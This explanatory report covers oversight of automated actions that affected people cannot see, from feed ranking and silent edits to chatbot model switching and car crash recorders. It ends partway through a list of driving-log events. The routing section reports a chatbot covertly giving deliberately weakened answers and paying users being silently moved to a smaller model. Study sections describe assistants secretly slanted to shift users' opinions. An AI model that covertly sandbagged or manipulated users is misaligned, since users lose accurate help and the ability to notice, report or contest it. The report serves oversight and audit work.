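# Oversight of AI actions that the affected people cannot see

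## Why people miss what an AI does to them, and what oversight remains

Many automated systems act on people who never find out about it. For example, when a car drifts towards the edge of its lane, lane-keeping software nudges the steering back, and the driver takes the slight tug for the slope of the road. A woman posts a notice about a tenants' meeting, and the platform's ranking system places it so low that a few dozen of her followers see it instead of several hundred. A man buys fifty shares through an app, and his broker's software sends the order to one trading firm rather than another, which changes his price by a fraction of a cent per share. Overseeing such systems mostly means establishing afterwards what the software did, to whom, and whether a rule allowed it.

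Each of these is an *unperceived intervention*, an action by an automated system that changes something for a person who has no ordinary way to notice it. An engineer could find the steering correction in the car's data, but the driver doesn't have that access, and it wouldn't count as an ordinary way to notice. The *affected person* is anyone whose situation the system changes, whether or not they use it, so the term includes the cyclist beside the car and the tenants who never heard about the meeting. The *operator* is the firm or person who runs the system and could in principle see what it does, though an operator that keeps no records may know as little as the people affected. For the car, the operator is usually the manufacturer, which controls the software and its data, and not the driver.

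### Three reasons for not noticing

Some actions happen too fast or too far inside a machine for anyone to perceive. The steering correction may last only a fraction of a second. The broker's software chooses a destination after the customer taps and before the confirmation appears, and nothing on his screen changes in between.

The woman with the tenants' notice has a different problem. She can see her post, and it looks as it should, but she cannot see the audience it would have had if the platform had ranked it higher. Similarly, the man with the shares can see the price he got but not the price he would have got elsewhere.

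The third reason is that the result often looks like the person's own doing, or like chance. If a post gets little response because it was ranked low, it can simply look dull. Readers can also miss how ranking affects their own choices. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 Reddit users in the United States screenshots of the site's popular feed, ten posts at a time, and asked them to pick one to three posts they would like to read. The researchers rotated the order of the same ten posts, so a post that came first for one participant could come eighth for another. Moving a post from first place to somewhere between sixth and tenth cut the odds that a participant would choose it by about 40%. Yet when asked how they had chosen, 94% of participants named the content of the posts and only 4.6% named position. Participants also did not rate the higher posts as significantly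 more relevant, trustworthy or well made.

The order of the posts was visible throughout, which makes the result more striking than it would be for a hidden setting. The 40% may not carry over from static screenshots to a live feed. But people's mistakes about what had influenced their choices are a small example of the wider difficulty.

These reasons call for different remedies. If an action happens too fast for people to notice, a recording that someone can replay slowly may be enough. If people cannot see what else the system could have done, a recording helps little unless it also includes the options the system did not choose. People who mistake the result for their own choice will not look for a recording, so someone else has to tell them what the system did.

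### What the awareness studies found

The best-known early measurement concerns Facebook, whose news feed was already selecting among friends' posts. *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to roughly match the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and income. One question was whether a public post by an imaginary friend would appear in the participant's feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook left anything out. The researchers then showed each participant everything their friends had posted next to what Facebook had displayed.

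Until then, the unaware users had thought they missed posts because they scrolled too quickly or didn't visit often enough. Seven had assumed that friends who were absent from the feed did not post. Some had concluded that a friend was keeping things from them because the two were not close, when the feed's ranking had left out the friend's posts.

The study also compared participants who knew about the filter with those who did not. Years on Facebook, number of friends and the share of posts hidden made no noticeable difference, so seeing the filter's results was not enough to reveal it. Activity did matter, since everyone who opened Facebook more than 20 times a day knew, as did all seven participants who managed a page or group. Facebook showed those managers how many people each post had reached, which other users could not see, and several inferred from the uneven numbers that something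 was choosing the audience. The sample was small, with only seven managers among 40 people around one university town, so it cannot give a national rate, let alone a current one.

Newer surveys ask different questions, so they can't be used to show a trend. Gallup (2025) surveyed 3,975 US adults in late 2024. 99% reported that in the past week they had used at least one of six common products that contain AI, but only 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product. That gap reflects whether people recognise that AI is present, which is easier than noticing what it did. IRTIS's *Czech children and adolescents on the internet* (2026) comes closer to the old Facebook question. In a representative survey of 2,567 people aged 9 to 17, 45.3% of the adolescents were unsure whether the first post they see is their contact's most recent one. EU Kids Online (2026) surveyed 28,465 children in 19 countries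 and found that their understanding of how algorithms shape what they see lagged behind their technical skills. The Lisbon Council's *attitudes towards social media algorithms* reproduces a 2025 Euroconsumers survey of 3,351 people in five EU countries, in which 42% said they do not notice algorithms shaping their feeds. People may not know what they fail to notice, so the true share could well be higher.

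The evidence that teaching people would help is weaker than one would hope. *When knowing more means doing less*, a survey of 348 Americans aged 18 to 25 from May 2025, found that those who knew more about feed algorithms trusted the content less but were less inclined to correct misinformation or flag it to the platform. The paper suggests resignation as the explanation, though it did not measure it directly. Heavier users knew less, the reverse of the pattern in Champaign. The survey questioned an online panel only once, so it cannot show that knowledge causes inaction, but it gives no support to a plan that relies on informed users for oversight.

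### Whether unnoticed influence is a wrong

In *Invisible Influence*, a 2019 conference paper, the philosopher Daniel Susser argues that hidden influence threatens people's autonomy. He starts from a familiar claim in behavioural economics, that the setting of a choice affects what people choose. For example, diners take more of whatever food is at eye level. Online, software can change the setting for each person, using data about that person's habits and weaknesses. People don't notice these changes because they stop paying attention to tools they have mastered, as a carpenter pays attention to the nail rather than the hammer. Susser defines manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on how someone decides. A person acts autonomously when she acts for reasons she recognises as her own, but under a hidden influence she acts for reasons she does not understand and therefore cannot endorse.

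In one of his examples, Uber's app used to show drivers a coloured map of demand with the exact extra pay on offer in each area. In October 2015 Uber removed the figures but kept the colours. Drivers had by then learned to follow the colours, and the new map relied on that habit without showing them what the trip would pay.

One reply is that much useful automation works because it needs no attention. Susser largely agrees. He cites the designer Don Norman, who held that people should notice their tools only when the tools break, and he accepts that invisibility makes for a better experience. Lane-keeping software that asked permission before each correction would be useless. The study of Facebook users also gives this reply some support. More than half of them came to appreciate the filter during the study, and when Eslami and colleagues let them reassign a sample of posts between "shown"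 and "hidden", they moved only 17% on average. They were much less content with whose posts the filter showed, and moved 43% of their friends to a different level of visibility.

I think the reply wins on attention and leaves accountability where it was.

Someone can look up a steering correction later even if nobody watches every one. Susser's argument also applies to fewer cases than its title suggests. It fits a feed or a driver's map, which influence what people choose. A steering correction bypasses the driver's reasoning altogether, as order routing bypasses the customer's, and complaints in those cases would be about safety or money.

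Susser asks for interfaces that sometimes reveal their workings, full openness from firms about the purposes and mechanisms of their systems, and a strict duty of care towards users. Only the change to interfaces would demand much of users' attention. The other two depend on outsiders being able to check the firm.

### Which protections fail

Consent is the first safeguard to fail. When people open an account or buy a car, they accept terms that cover a broad class of actions in advance. They cannot refuse a particular action they do not know about, or withdraw their agreement in response to it.

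People can't complain about something they haven't noticed. The Facebook users who blamed their own scrolling saw no reason to complain about Facebook, so low complaint numbers are poor evidence that a system treats people well. Some people do find out, and a hidden demotion (showing a post or account to fewer people without removing it) has led to a court case, but a remedy that depends on lucky discovery will miss most of those affected.

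Switching providers works when customers can compare them. To do that, the man with the fifty shares would need to know what other brokers' software would have obtained for the same order at the same moment. The cyclist beside the car never chose a provider and so cannot switch to another.

The remaining form of oversight is a person who can step in. A driver can overrule a steering correction if she feels it and has time to resist, and a moderator can reverse a demotion that appears on his screen. But neither can do anything about an action that is over before they perceive it or that the software never shows them, even if they are nominally in charge.

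### What remains

Three protections survive because none of them requires the affected person to notice anything at the time.

An *event log* is an automatic, time-stamped record of what a system did and on what inputs. A car's crash recorder is a narrow example. The operator's engineers usually read the log, and regulators, courts and accident investigators read it when they have the power to demand it. Affected people seldom see it and would often need an expert to understand it.

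*Disclosure* is notice, from the operator or someone else who knows, that a system has acted on a person or routinely acts on people like them. It goes to the affected person, who can then complain, appeal or leave. This restores some of the protections that had failed, if the notice arrives while there is still something to contest. A general line in the terms of service does much less, since the woman cannot learn from it that anything happened to her post.

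An *after-the-fact audit* is a check of past behaviour against a rule, using records or tests. The auditor may work for the operator, a regulator or neither, and the findings go to whoever can order a change. An audit can also detect what no individual could, such as a small loss on each of a million orders.

Logging, auditing and notification depend on one another. Without a log, an auditor can only test how the system behaves today, and an operator that wants to notify people has to guess whom the system affected. The log, in turn, protects people only if someone reads it.

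Oversight also depends on the kind of log kept. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) distinguish between records *from* a system, which show how it ran, and records *about* it, such as risk assessments, test criteria and staff manuals. An operator can have many risk assessments and still be unable to tell what happened to a particular post. They say useful records are relevant to the question, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who must judge them. They also warn that logs of what a system did to people often record what those people did, so logs meant for overseeing the software can be used to watch its users or the staff. Their survey of 100 practitioners found that some employees resisted record-keeping for accountability. Anyone setting up a log has to decide who may read it as well as what it records.

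### The three EU laws

Much of the law on such records and notices comes from the European Union, and three of its statutes recur in this report. The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR) requires those who process personal data to keep records of the processing and show them to regulators on request, and it gives individuals a right to obtain the data held about them. The *Digital Services Act*, which covers online platforms and other intermediaries, requires platforms to give users reasons for restricting their content, including by demotion. It also requires yearly independent audits of the largest platforms. The *AI Act* sorts AI systems by risk and sets its heaviest duties for those it classes as high-risk, including automatic logging, technical documentation and human oversight.

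Those high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The first date applies to systems in uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the second to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Until those dates, the AI Act does not require operators of high-risk systems to keep logs, so an auditor who wants them must rely on the GDPR, industry rules, or whatever the firm's engineers chose to save.

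## Finding the unseen interventions and ranking them by risk

An operator cannot log, disclose or audit an intervention it does not know about, so it starts by listing every point where its system changes something for a person. It then compares what happens with the system on and off to test whether that person could notice each change. Last, it grades each change by how bad the harm could be, whether anyone can undo it, how many people it reaches, and how far the system can overrule a human. Few operators have the resources to record everything in detail, so they use the grades to decide where to focus.

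These questions have precedents. Article 7 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to weigh very similar ones before it adds a use to the high-risk list. The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, grades hazards by severity, by how often the dangerous situation arises, and by whether the driver could still control the car.

### Making the list

The safest way to build the list is to follow a person's input through the system until it reaches someone. At each step, the operator asks whether software alters, reorders, delays, withholds or replaces it. A video site, for example, would follow a clip through compression, clean-up, captioning and ranking. Each entry should record what triggers the change, whom it affects, what those people would see, the largest change the software can make, and who can switch it off.

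Operators easily miss changes they think of as experiments, default settings or conveniences. Three well-documented *silent corrections* (unmarked changes a system makes to someone's input or work) began that way.

In the summer of 2025, YouTube ran an experiment in which software removed blur and noise from some Shorts, its short vertical videos, after creators had uploaded them. PetaPixel's *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users’ Videos Without Their Consent* (2025) describes sharper wrinkles in clothes, skin that looked smoother or more textured, and ears that sometimes warped. Android Authority reported that YouTube had not asked the creators and that they could not turn the processing off. According to PPC Land, complaints on social media went back to at least June, but the edits became widely known only in August. TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes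 with machine learning* recounts that the musician Rick Beato thought he looked odd in a clip from one of his interviews. Another musician, Rhett Shull, showed his viewers how the YouTube copy of one of his videos differed from the Instagram copy.

YouTube's creator liaison then confirmed the experiment in a post on 20 August, which RouteNote's *YouTube has been quietly editing creators’ videos with AI* reproduces. The liaison wrote "No GenAI, no upscaling", described the process as "traditional machine learning" and compared it to what a smartphone does while recording. That comparison leaves out what bothered the creators, which was that YouTube changed clips they had already handed over. Someone who films on a phone sees the processed clip before deciding to publish it. Tubefilter (2025) reported that Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh, also objected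 that machine learning is a branch of AI. The label hardly matters for an inventory, but an operator that listed only its "generative AI" features would have left this one out.

The Xerox case involved no AI in today's sense. In 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel found that some Xerox office machines changed numbers in the documents they scanned, turning sixes into eights and vice versa, as he recounts in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*. ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw* reports that a room dimension of 21.11 metres on one building plan came out as 14.13. The errors came from the software that compressed the files. It searched the page for similar small patches, stored one, and pasted it wherever it had found a match. When it wrongly matched two digits, the copy showed a clear but wrong digit, so the reader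 had less reason to check the original than if the digit had been blurred.

A Xerox vice president said users would not see the problem on the factory default settings, but Slashdot's *Xerox Confirms To David Kriesel Number Mangling Occuring On Factory Settings* reported that Kriesel reproduced it on those settings. Xerox already had a description of the fault but was wrong about who was exposed to it. An inventory entry therefore needs a test on the settings customers use.

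A silent correction can persist for years after it becomes known, as Microsoft Excel shows. Biologists give genes short names such as SEPT2 and MARCH1, and Excel turns these into dates (2 September and 1 March) when someone types, pastes or opens them in a spreadsheet. Researchers described the problem in 2004. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* found such errors in 704 (19.6%) of 3,597 papers with Excel gene lists, published in 18 journals from 2005 to 2015.

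That finding drew a lot of attention, so Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, expected the rate to fall. They scanned open-access genomics papers from 2014 to 2020 and confirmed errors in 3,436 of the 11,117 that had Excel gene lists (30.9%). The yearly share stayed between 28% and 33%. The new scan covered many more journals and also caught dates that had turned into five-digit numbers, so the jump from 19.6% does not mean that scientists became more careless. The results do show that publicity barely helped. *Gene Updater*, a paper about a repair tool, reported a similar result from a small later check, which found date errors in 28 of 81 files with gene names from June 2022.

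Some scientists argue that these errors rarely affect a paper's conclusions. Abeysooriya and colleagues reply that they are a symptom of a larger problem, because errors in big spreadsheets arise silently and are very hard to find. Some are also hard to reverse. MARC1 and MARCH1 both turn into 1 March, so the repair tool could not recover the right gene unless the file contained another identifier. The committee that names human genes eventually renamed the most vulnerable ones (SEPT1 became SEPTIN1), and in 2023 Microsoft added a setting to switch the conversion off. The conversion was never technically necessary, since Abeysooriya and colleagues had found in their tests that two other spreadsheet programs, LibreOffice and Gnumeric, left the names unchanged.

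### Chatbots that switch models

Routers, software that decides which AI model answers a message, are a newer entry on the list. Companies use them to save computing power or to keep risky requests away from their most capable models. The user may get a worse answer and can seldom tell from the text alone which model wrote it.

Anthropic went further in June 2026 with its model Claude Fable 5. Requests about cybersecurity or biology went to a weaker model, and the user saw a notice. But when the system detected work on developing cutting-edge AI, Fable 5 itself gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the evidence for this was a paragraph in a 319-page safety document. Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

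Hiding such a limit makes it harder for determined rule-breakers to learn which requests to rephrase, but it also leaves honest users relying on bad answers and unable to report false alarms they don't know about. After researchers protested, Anthropic dropped the concealment within about a day and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go visibly to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to a company post that Willison quotes.

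Providers now differ in how much they tell the user:

- **Anthropic** shows a notice in its apps and labels the reply with the model that wrote it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Users can turn automatic switching off, in which case the conversation pauses. Developers who build on Claude have to set up switching themselves, so their own customers depend on them to pass the notice on.
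- **OpenAI** is inconsistent. In September 2025 it began moving sensitive or emotional ChatGPT conversations to other models, one message at a time. Its head of ChatGPT said the chatbot would name the active model "when asked", in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. In Codex, its coding tool, a notice does appear when a cybersecurity check reroutes a request, as Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, describes. That notice came after launch: a user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted OpenAI as still planning it.
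- **Google**'s practice is unclear. Some users told Android Authority that Gemini switched to the lighter Flash model when they had selected Pro.

The most detailed complaints about ChatGPT date from July and August 2026. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, paying subscribers wrote that they had selected GPT-5.6 Pro and the screen still showed it, but the technical data returned with the reply listed GPT-5.5 mini, a much smaller model. One subscriber sent the same hard question through five settings, judged the answers without knowing which setting had produced each, and ranked Pro last, below the fastest and cheapest setting.

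A reply in the same thread, apparently from OpenAI's support staff, said that "account activity" could temporarily limit access to some models but gave no details of the checks. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting model feature access* says users "may" receive a notification. The subscribers' reports do not show how many people the switch affected, but several subscribers independently found the same mismatch in the data. An operator can look for it just as easily by recording which model the user selected and which one answered, then counting how often they differ.

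### Testing whether anyone could notice

Shull's comparison of two copies was a rough version of the second step. A more careful test has three parts. Engineers first run the same inputs with the system on and off and measure the differences by machine. They then show people only the processed version and ask whether anything seems wrong. Finally, they show people both versions side by side. A change that people can identify only in the side-by-side comparison counts as an unperceived intervention, because they normally see only the processed version.

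Some systems do not allow such a simple comparison. For a car, engineers can replay recorded drives in a simulator with the steering correction disabled. For a ranking system, the operator can leave a random group of posts untouched and compare their reach with that of the other posts. Testers should also check how the system affects people who never chose it, such as other road users.

Experiments with writing assistants show that asking people whether a system influenced them is a poor substitute. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two thirds of them got suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model, which had hidden instructions to favour one side. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unassisted group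 to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Participants wrote 63% of the sentences entirely by themselves, so they weren't just accepting whatever the assistant suggested.

In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, against 35% of those without one. Yet few noticed the slant. Only 10% of people who already shared the assistant's view found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

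*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) helps explain why. Interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions showed that writers spent much of the time they would have used to form their own ideas judging the suggestions instead. They still felt in full control because they could, in principle, edit anything.

Telling people that the assistant was biased did not help either. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports two further experiments by a Cornell-led team, with 2,582 participants in all. In the first, slanted suggestions about standardised tests moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and opinions shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggested words. In the second, the researchers told some participants about the bias beforehand and others afterwards, and neither message reduced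 the shift.

### How much covert influence achieves

All these experiments had people write about a subject with the help of an assistant that was slanted on that subject. The best evidence suggests that hidden influence achieves much less in everyday use. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a working chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against their view.

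Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that included zero. The one open conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert effect was just detectable on a more sensitive three-question scale, at about a tenth the size of the open effect.

One reason is that the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities had more than twice as many persuasive conversations, yet their opinions shifted no more than other people's. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark is a weak form of persuasion. The sentences that named basic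 income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while a covert remark might have been weeks old by the final survey. In an earlier test on the same platform, an effect on views of social media shrank by about 40% in three weeks. But even people whose chats had offered an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey shifted less than a third as much as those in the open conversation.

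Concealment alone does not seem to make influence weak. The slant in the standardised-testing experiment was also hidden, and it moved people about as far on a five-point scale as the open conversation about basic income did. The subjects differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but in both cases people spent several minutes on the disputed question. It would therefore make sense to rate a slanted tool for writing about politics as much riskier than a general chatbot that slips in an occasional slanted remark.

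A low risk grade for the chatbot would still need to be conditional, because Velez and colleagues changed only its instructions and kept them restrained, while a company could train a model to be more persuasive. They also note that an effect this small could matter in a close election. On average, their users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. The difference was about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale, which is detectable when comparing large groups but too small to give any single user grounds for a complaint.

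### Grading, and how Boeing's grade failed

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a risk grade can be wrong even when the manufacturer knows exactly what its software does. The aircraft's MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) program pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the first design, MCAS acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, when it received signals of both a steep nose angle and a strong acceleration. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time.

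In 2016, after test flights showed poor handling at low speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to cover low speeds as well. Control surfaces have less effect in slow flight, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original. It also dropped the acceleration condition, which meant a single faulty nose-angle sensor could activate MCAS. Boeing kept its earlier rating of "major", two levels below "catastrophic", for an unintended activation in normal flight.

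The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would notice the movement and counter it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by making the stabiliser move, without reproducing the sensor failure that would cause it. In a real failure the crew also faced a stall warning and false speed and altitude alerts. The House transportation committee's final report, from September 2020, found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Most airline pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had got permission to leave it out of their manual.

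Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The pilots of the first, a Lion Air flight, noticed that something was forcing the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times. But they could not tell which system was doing it, or that it would start again a few seconds after each correction.

Boeing's mistake suggests some rules for grading an unseen intervention. Graders should assume that the system will malfunction, and may do so repeatedly, rather than work normally. If the grade depends on a human reacting in time, ordinary users need to have shown that they can do so in a realistic test with all the other alarms sounding. Graders should also record the limit they assume on the system's authority, so that raising the limit automatically reopens the grade.

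The table below applies this to three interventions. Severity is high if a malfunction could kill or seriously injure someone, and medium if it could cause someone to lose income, a right or a chance to be heard.

| | Lane keeping | Post demotion | Video enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system changes | The car's direction | The audience for a post | The look of a face, voice or object in a clip |
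| Comparison to run | Replay drives in a simulator with corrections on and off | Leave a random group of posts at normal rank and compare audiences | Compare the upload with the published copy |
| Can the person notice? | Sometimes: the driver may feel a tug, but a cyclist cannot tell who steered | No: the author sees only the post | Rarely, without a second copy |
| Severity | High: a wrong correction can cause a crash | Medium: lost income or a missed public event | Low for entertainment, higher for evidence or news |
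| Reversibility | None after a crash | Partial: the operator can restore the rank but not the lost days | Good, if the operator keeps the original |
| People reached | Few per event, but every car with the same software | Potentially millions of authors and readers | Potentially millions of viewers |
| Power over a human | Limited: the driver can resist if she reacts in time | Complete: the author cannot override it | Complete, unless creators can switch it off |
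| Overall grade | High | Medium | Low |

It is safer to put any entry with severe and irreversible harm at the top, and to order the rest by reach and power over humans, than to turn the rows into numbers and add them up. With a sum, demotion could outrank lane keeping because it reaches millions of people, and an intervention with a fatal outcome could rank low because it reaches few.

Lane keeping would rank even higher without a cap on its strength. Where UN Regulation 79 on steering equipment applies, a driver must be able to override a lane-keeping correction with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. An entry should name limits like this. If a software update lets the car steer harder or at higher speeds, the operator has to retest whether drivers react in time.

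The other two grades depend more on who is using the system. Demoting a joke does its author little harm, but if the system demotes the notice of a tenants' meeting until the meeting is over, no appeal can repair the harm. Similarly, smoothing the skin in a music clip is a matter of taste, but the same software could erase a bruise from a video of an assault. An operator that cannot tell such uses apart should assign the grade that fits the more harmful one, or at least keep the original file.

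## Recording what a vehicle's software did

Nearly every new car sold in the United States carries a crash recorder, but US rules do not require it to show whether the driver or the software braked or steered. Regulators wrote those rules mainly to learn how crashes happen and how well airbags work. Someone investigating a lane-keeping correction therefore often needs other records, and the most detailed ones tend to be on the manufacturer's servers.

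### How a crash recorder works

An *event data recorder* is the unit in a car that saves data from the seconds around a crash. It usually shares a housing with the electronics that fire the airbags. While the car is running, the recorder samples values such as speed and writes them to temporary memory. Each new value replaces the oldest one, so the memory never holds more than the last few seconds.

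The recorder keeps those seconds only if a trigger occurs. Part 563 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations governs these recorders in the US, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the country's car-safety regulator, is responsible for it. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2023) defines the trigger as a change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or the firing of an airbag or any other restraint that cannot be reset.

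The recorder then copies the buffer to permanent memory and adds measurements of the crash itself. A crash can cut off the car's battery, so capacitors store enough energy to finish the copying. If an airbag fired, the recorder must lock the record so that nothing can overwrite it. A later event may overwrite records of lesser events.

Part 563 lets manufacturers choose whether to install a recorder. If they install one, it must meet the rule's standards, and they must make a tool for reading it commercially available. The choice makes little difference in practice, since NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021 have a compliant recorder. But manufacturers have argued against stricter rules by pointing out that they are free to remove the recorders.

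### From 5 seconds to 20

Until recently, Part 563 called for 5 seconds of data before the crash, at two samples per second. Congress told NHTSA in 2015 to find out how long a recording investigators need, and NHTSA commissioned a study from Virginia Tech. The study found that in 80% of the rear-end crashes it examined, 64% of the intersection crashes and 88% of the crashes in which a car left the road, a 5-second recording began too late to show when the driver started to steer away.

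The researchers then used data from instrumented cars in ordinary traffic to see how long drivers' actions before a crash last. Twenty seconds covered 90% of cases. Without intersections, which take a long time to approach and cross, 12.3 seconds would have been enough.

In December 2024 NHTSA adopted the 20 seconds and raised the sampling rate to ten per second. To see what this changes, take a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h):

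| | Old requirement | New requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Recording before the crash | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Distance covered | 150 metres | 600 metres |
| Samples of each value | 11 | 201 |
| Distance between samples | 15 metres | 3 metres |

Suppose lane-keeping software turns the wheel for 0.3 seconds and then lets it return. The old recorder takes a sample every half second, so if the correction's timing is random, it falls entirely between two samples 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, the recorder captures a single reading, which an investigator could easily mistake for a twitch of the driver's hand. At ten samples per second, the same correction produces at least three readings in a row.

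Short bursts of braking are easier to reconstruct than brief steering corrections. Even if the recorder misses the braking, the car is going more slowly at the next sample. A steering correction changes the car's direction, which Part 563 does not require a recorder to store.

Even at the higher rate, the steering data may miss small movements. NHTSA gives the steering field's current resolution as 5 degrees, and a gentle lane-keeping correction on a motorway may turn the wheel by less than that. The new rule also keeps a wide timing tolerance, so a sample labelled as one second before the crash may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the crash itself. At 30 metres per second, that leaves the car's position uncertain by more than 30 metres, although the samples still show how its speed changed from one to the next.

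### The dispute over cost, and the delay

SAE International, an engineers' association that writes many of the industry's technical standards, objected that the extra seconds would mostly show a car driving normally. It also pointed out that the cars in the study lacked newer features such as automatic braking, which might have prevented some of the crashes or stepped in during the last 5 seconds. NHTSA replied that Congress had asked how much time investigators need, and that the study had answered this. It added that anti-lock brakes had sometimes come on as much as 9 seconds before a crash.

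NHTSA and manufacturers also disagreed about how much more memory would be needed. NHTSA calculated that recording all seven affected values at the new rate would take another 1.33 kilobytes per crash, about half a page of text. General Motors put the increase at more than 7 kilobytes because it records 46 values before a crash and prefers to sample them all at the same rate. Both figures can be right, since the rule does not apply to most of GM's 46 values. The manufacturers' association estimated the cost at $5.40 per car, plus an average of $8.4 million per manufacturer for development and testing.

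The rule could produce longer recordings that contain less about what the software did, because the fields about driver assistance are optional. The manufacturers' association warned that some firms might drop those fields to make room for the longer recording, and NHTSA accepted that a manufacturer short of memory could save only the required fields.

The new requirement was due to apply to cars built from September 2027, but manufacturers petitioned for more time. In May 2026, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) replaced that date with a gradual schedule. The share of a manufacturer's recorder-equipped cars that must comply is 25% from September 2028, 50% from September 2029, 75% from September 2030 and 100% from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until September 2032, and vehicles built in stages or altered before sale have until September 2033.

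NHTSA expects the delay to save the industry between $35.5 million and $89.8 million, mainly because manufacturers can change the hardware during model redesigns they would do anyway. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that the update needs little more than new software and some memory, and that full compliance would now come more than a decade after the deadline Congress had set. A group from the engineering body IEEE also opposed the delay and wanted NHTSA to adopt an IEEE standard for a recorder that distinguishes human from machine operation.

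Until 2031, an investigator will not be able to tell from a car's age alone which kind of recording to expect.

### What the fields say about who braked

Part 563 requires 15 values. Most concern the crash or the airbags, such as the change in speed during the impact, whether the driver wore a seat belt and how quickly each front airbag fired. Others are bookkeeping, such as whether the recorder saved a complete file. Three describe the speed, accelerator and brake before the crash.

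The accelerator field is defined as the acceleration the driver requested, measured by a sensor on the pedal, and the brake field as whether someone pressed the brake pedal. If software brakes while the driver's feet are on the floor, the record can therefore show "brake off" and a falling speed. An investigator might infer that the software was braking, but a steep hill or the driver lifting off the accelerator could also explain a modest loss of speed.

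Steering is not among the 15 required values. Manufacturers that do record it must follow the rule's format, which specifies the steering wheel's angle. That angle is the same whether the driver or a motor turned the wheel.

None of the fields that Part 563 requires shows whether software braked or steered. Two optional fields come close, recording whether the anti-lock brakes were working and whether stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, had engaged. Both systems are decades old, and Part 563 has no comparable field for lane keeping or automatic emergency braking.

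Many manufacturers record more than the rule requires. *NHTSA Crash Investigation Sampling System Event Data Recorder Data Element Benchmarking Study* (Firey, 2025) examined recorders from 18 recent models by 15 manufacturers. The number of extra fields ranged from nine to more than a hundred. Eight manufacturers recorded the status of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and seven recorded the status of automatic emergency braking. But none recorded whether the driver or the vehicle had requested braking, or whether the vehicle had intervened in the steering.

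A status field is useful but may not show whether a system was acting, since a system can be switched on without doing anything at that moment. Timing partly explains why the steering fields were missing. Firey took the list of these fields from UN Regulation 160, the international rule on crash recorders, which added them only in 2023, and the cars were from model years 2022 to 2024. Newer cars built for Europe may therefore record more of them.

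Several organisations had asked NHTSA to add such fields to the 2024 rule. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious accidents, said that understanding crashes involving driver assistance would take more kinds of data than Part 563 requires. NHTSA agreed that more fields might help but said they were outside the scope of a rule about recording duration. It may consider them in a later rule.

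### A log of who was driving

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on motorways and similar roads while the person in the driver's seat is allowed to do something else until the car signals them to take over. Because control can pass back and forth, investigators need to know who had it. According to the United Nations (2020) treaty record, the regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, which do not include the United States.

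The regulation requires a second recorder, the *data storage system for automated driving*, or DSSAD. The text that UNECE, the UN body responsible for the rule, adopted lists the occurrences it must log:

- **Switching on and off.** The log shows whether the driver switched the system off with the button or overrode it by steering, accelerating or braking.
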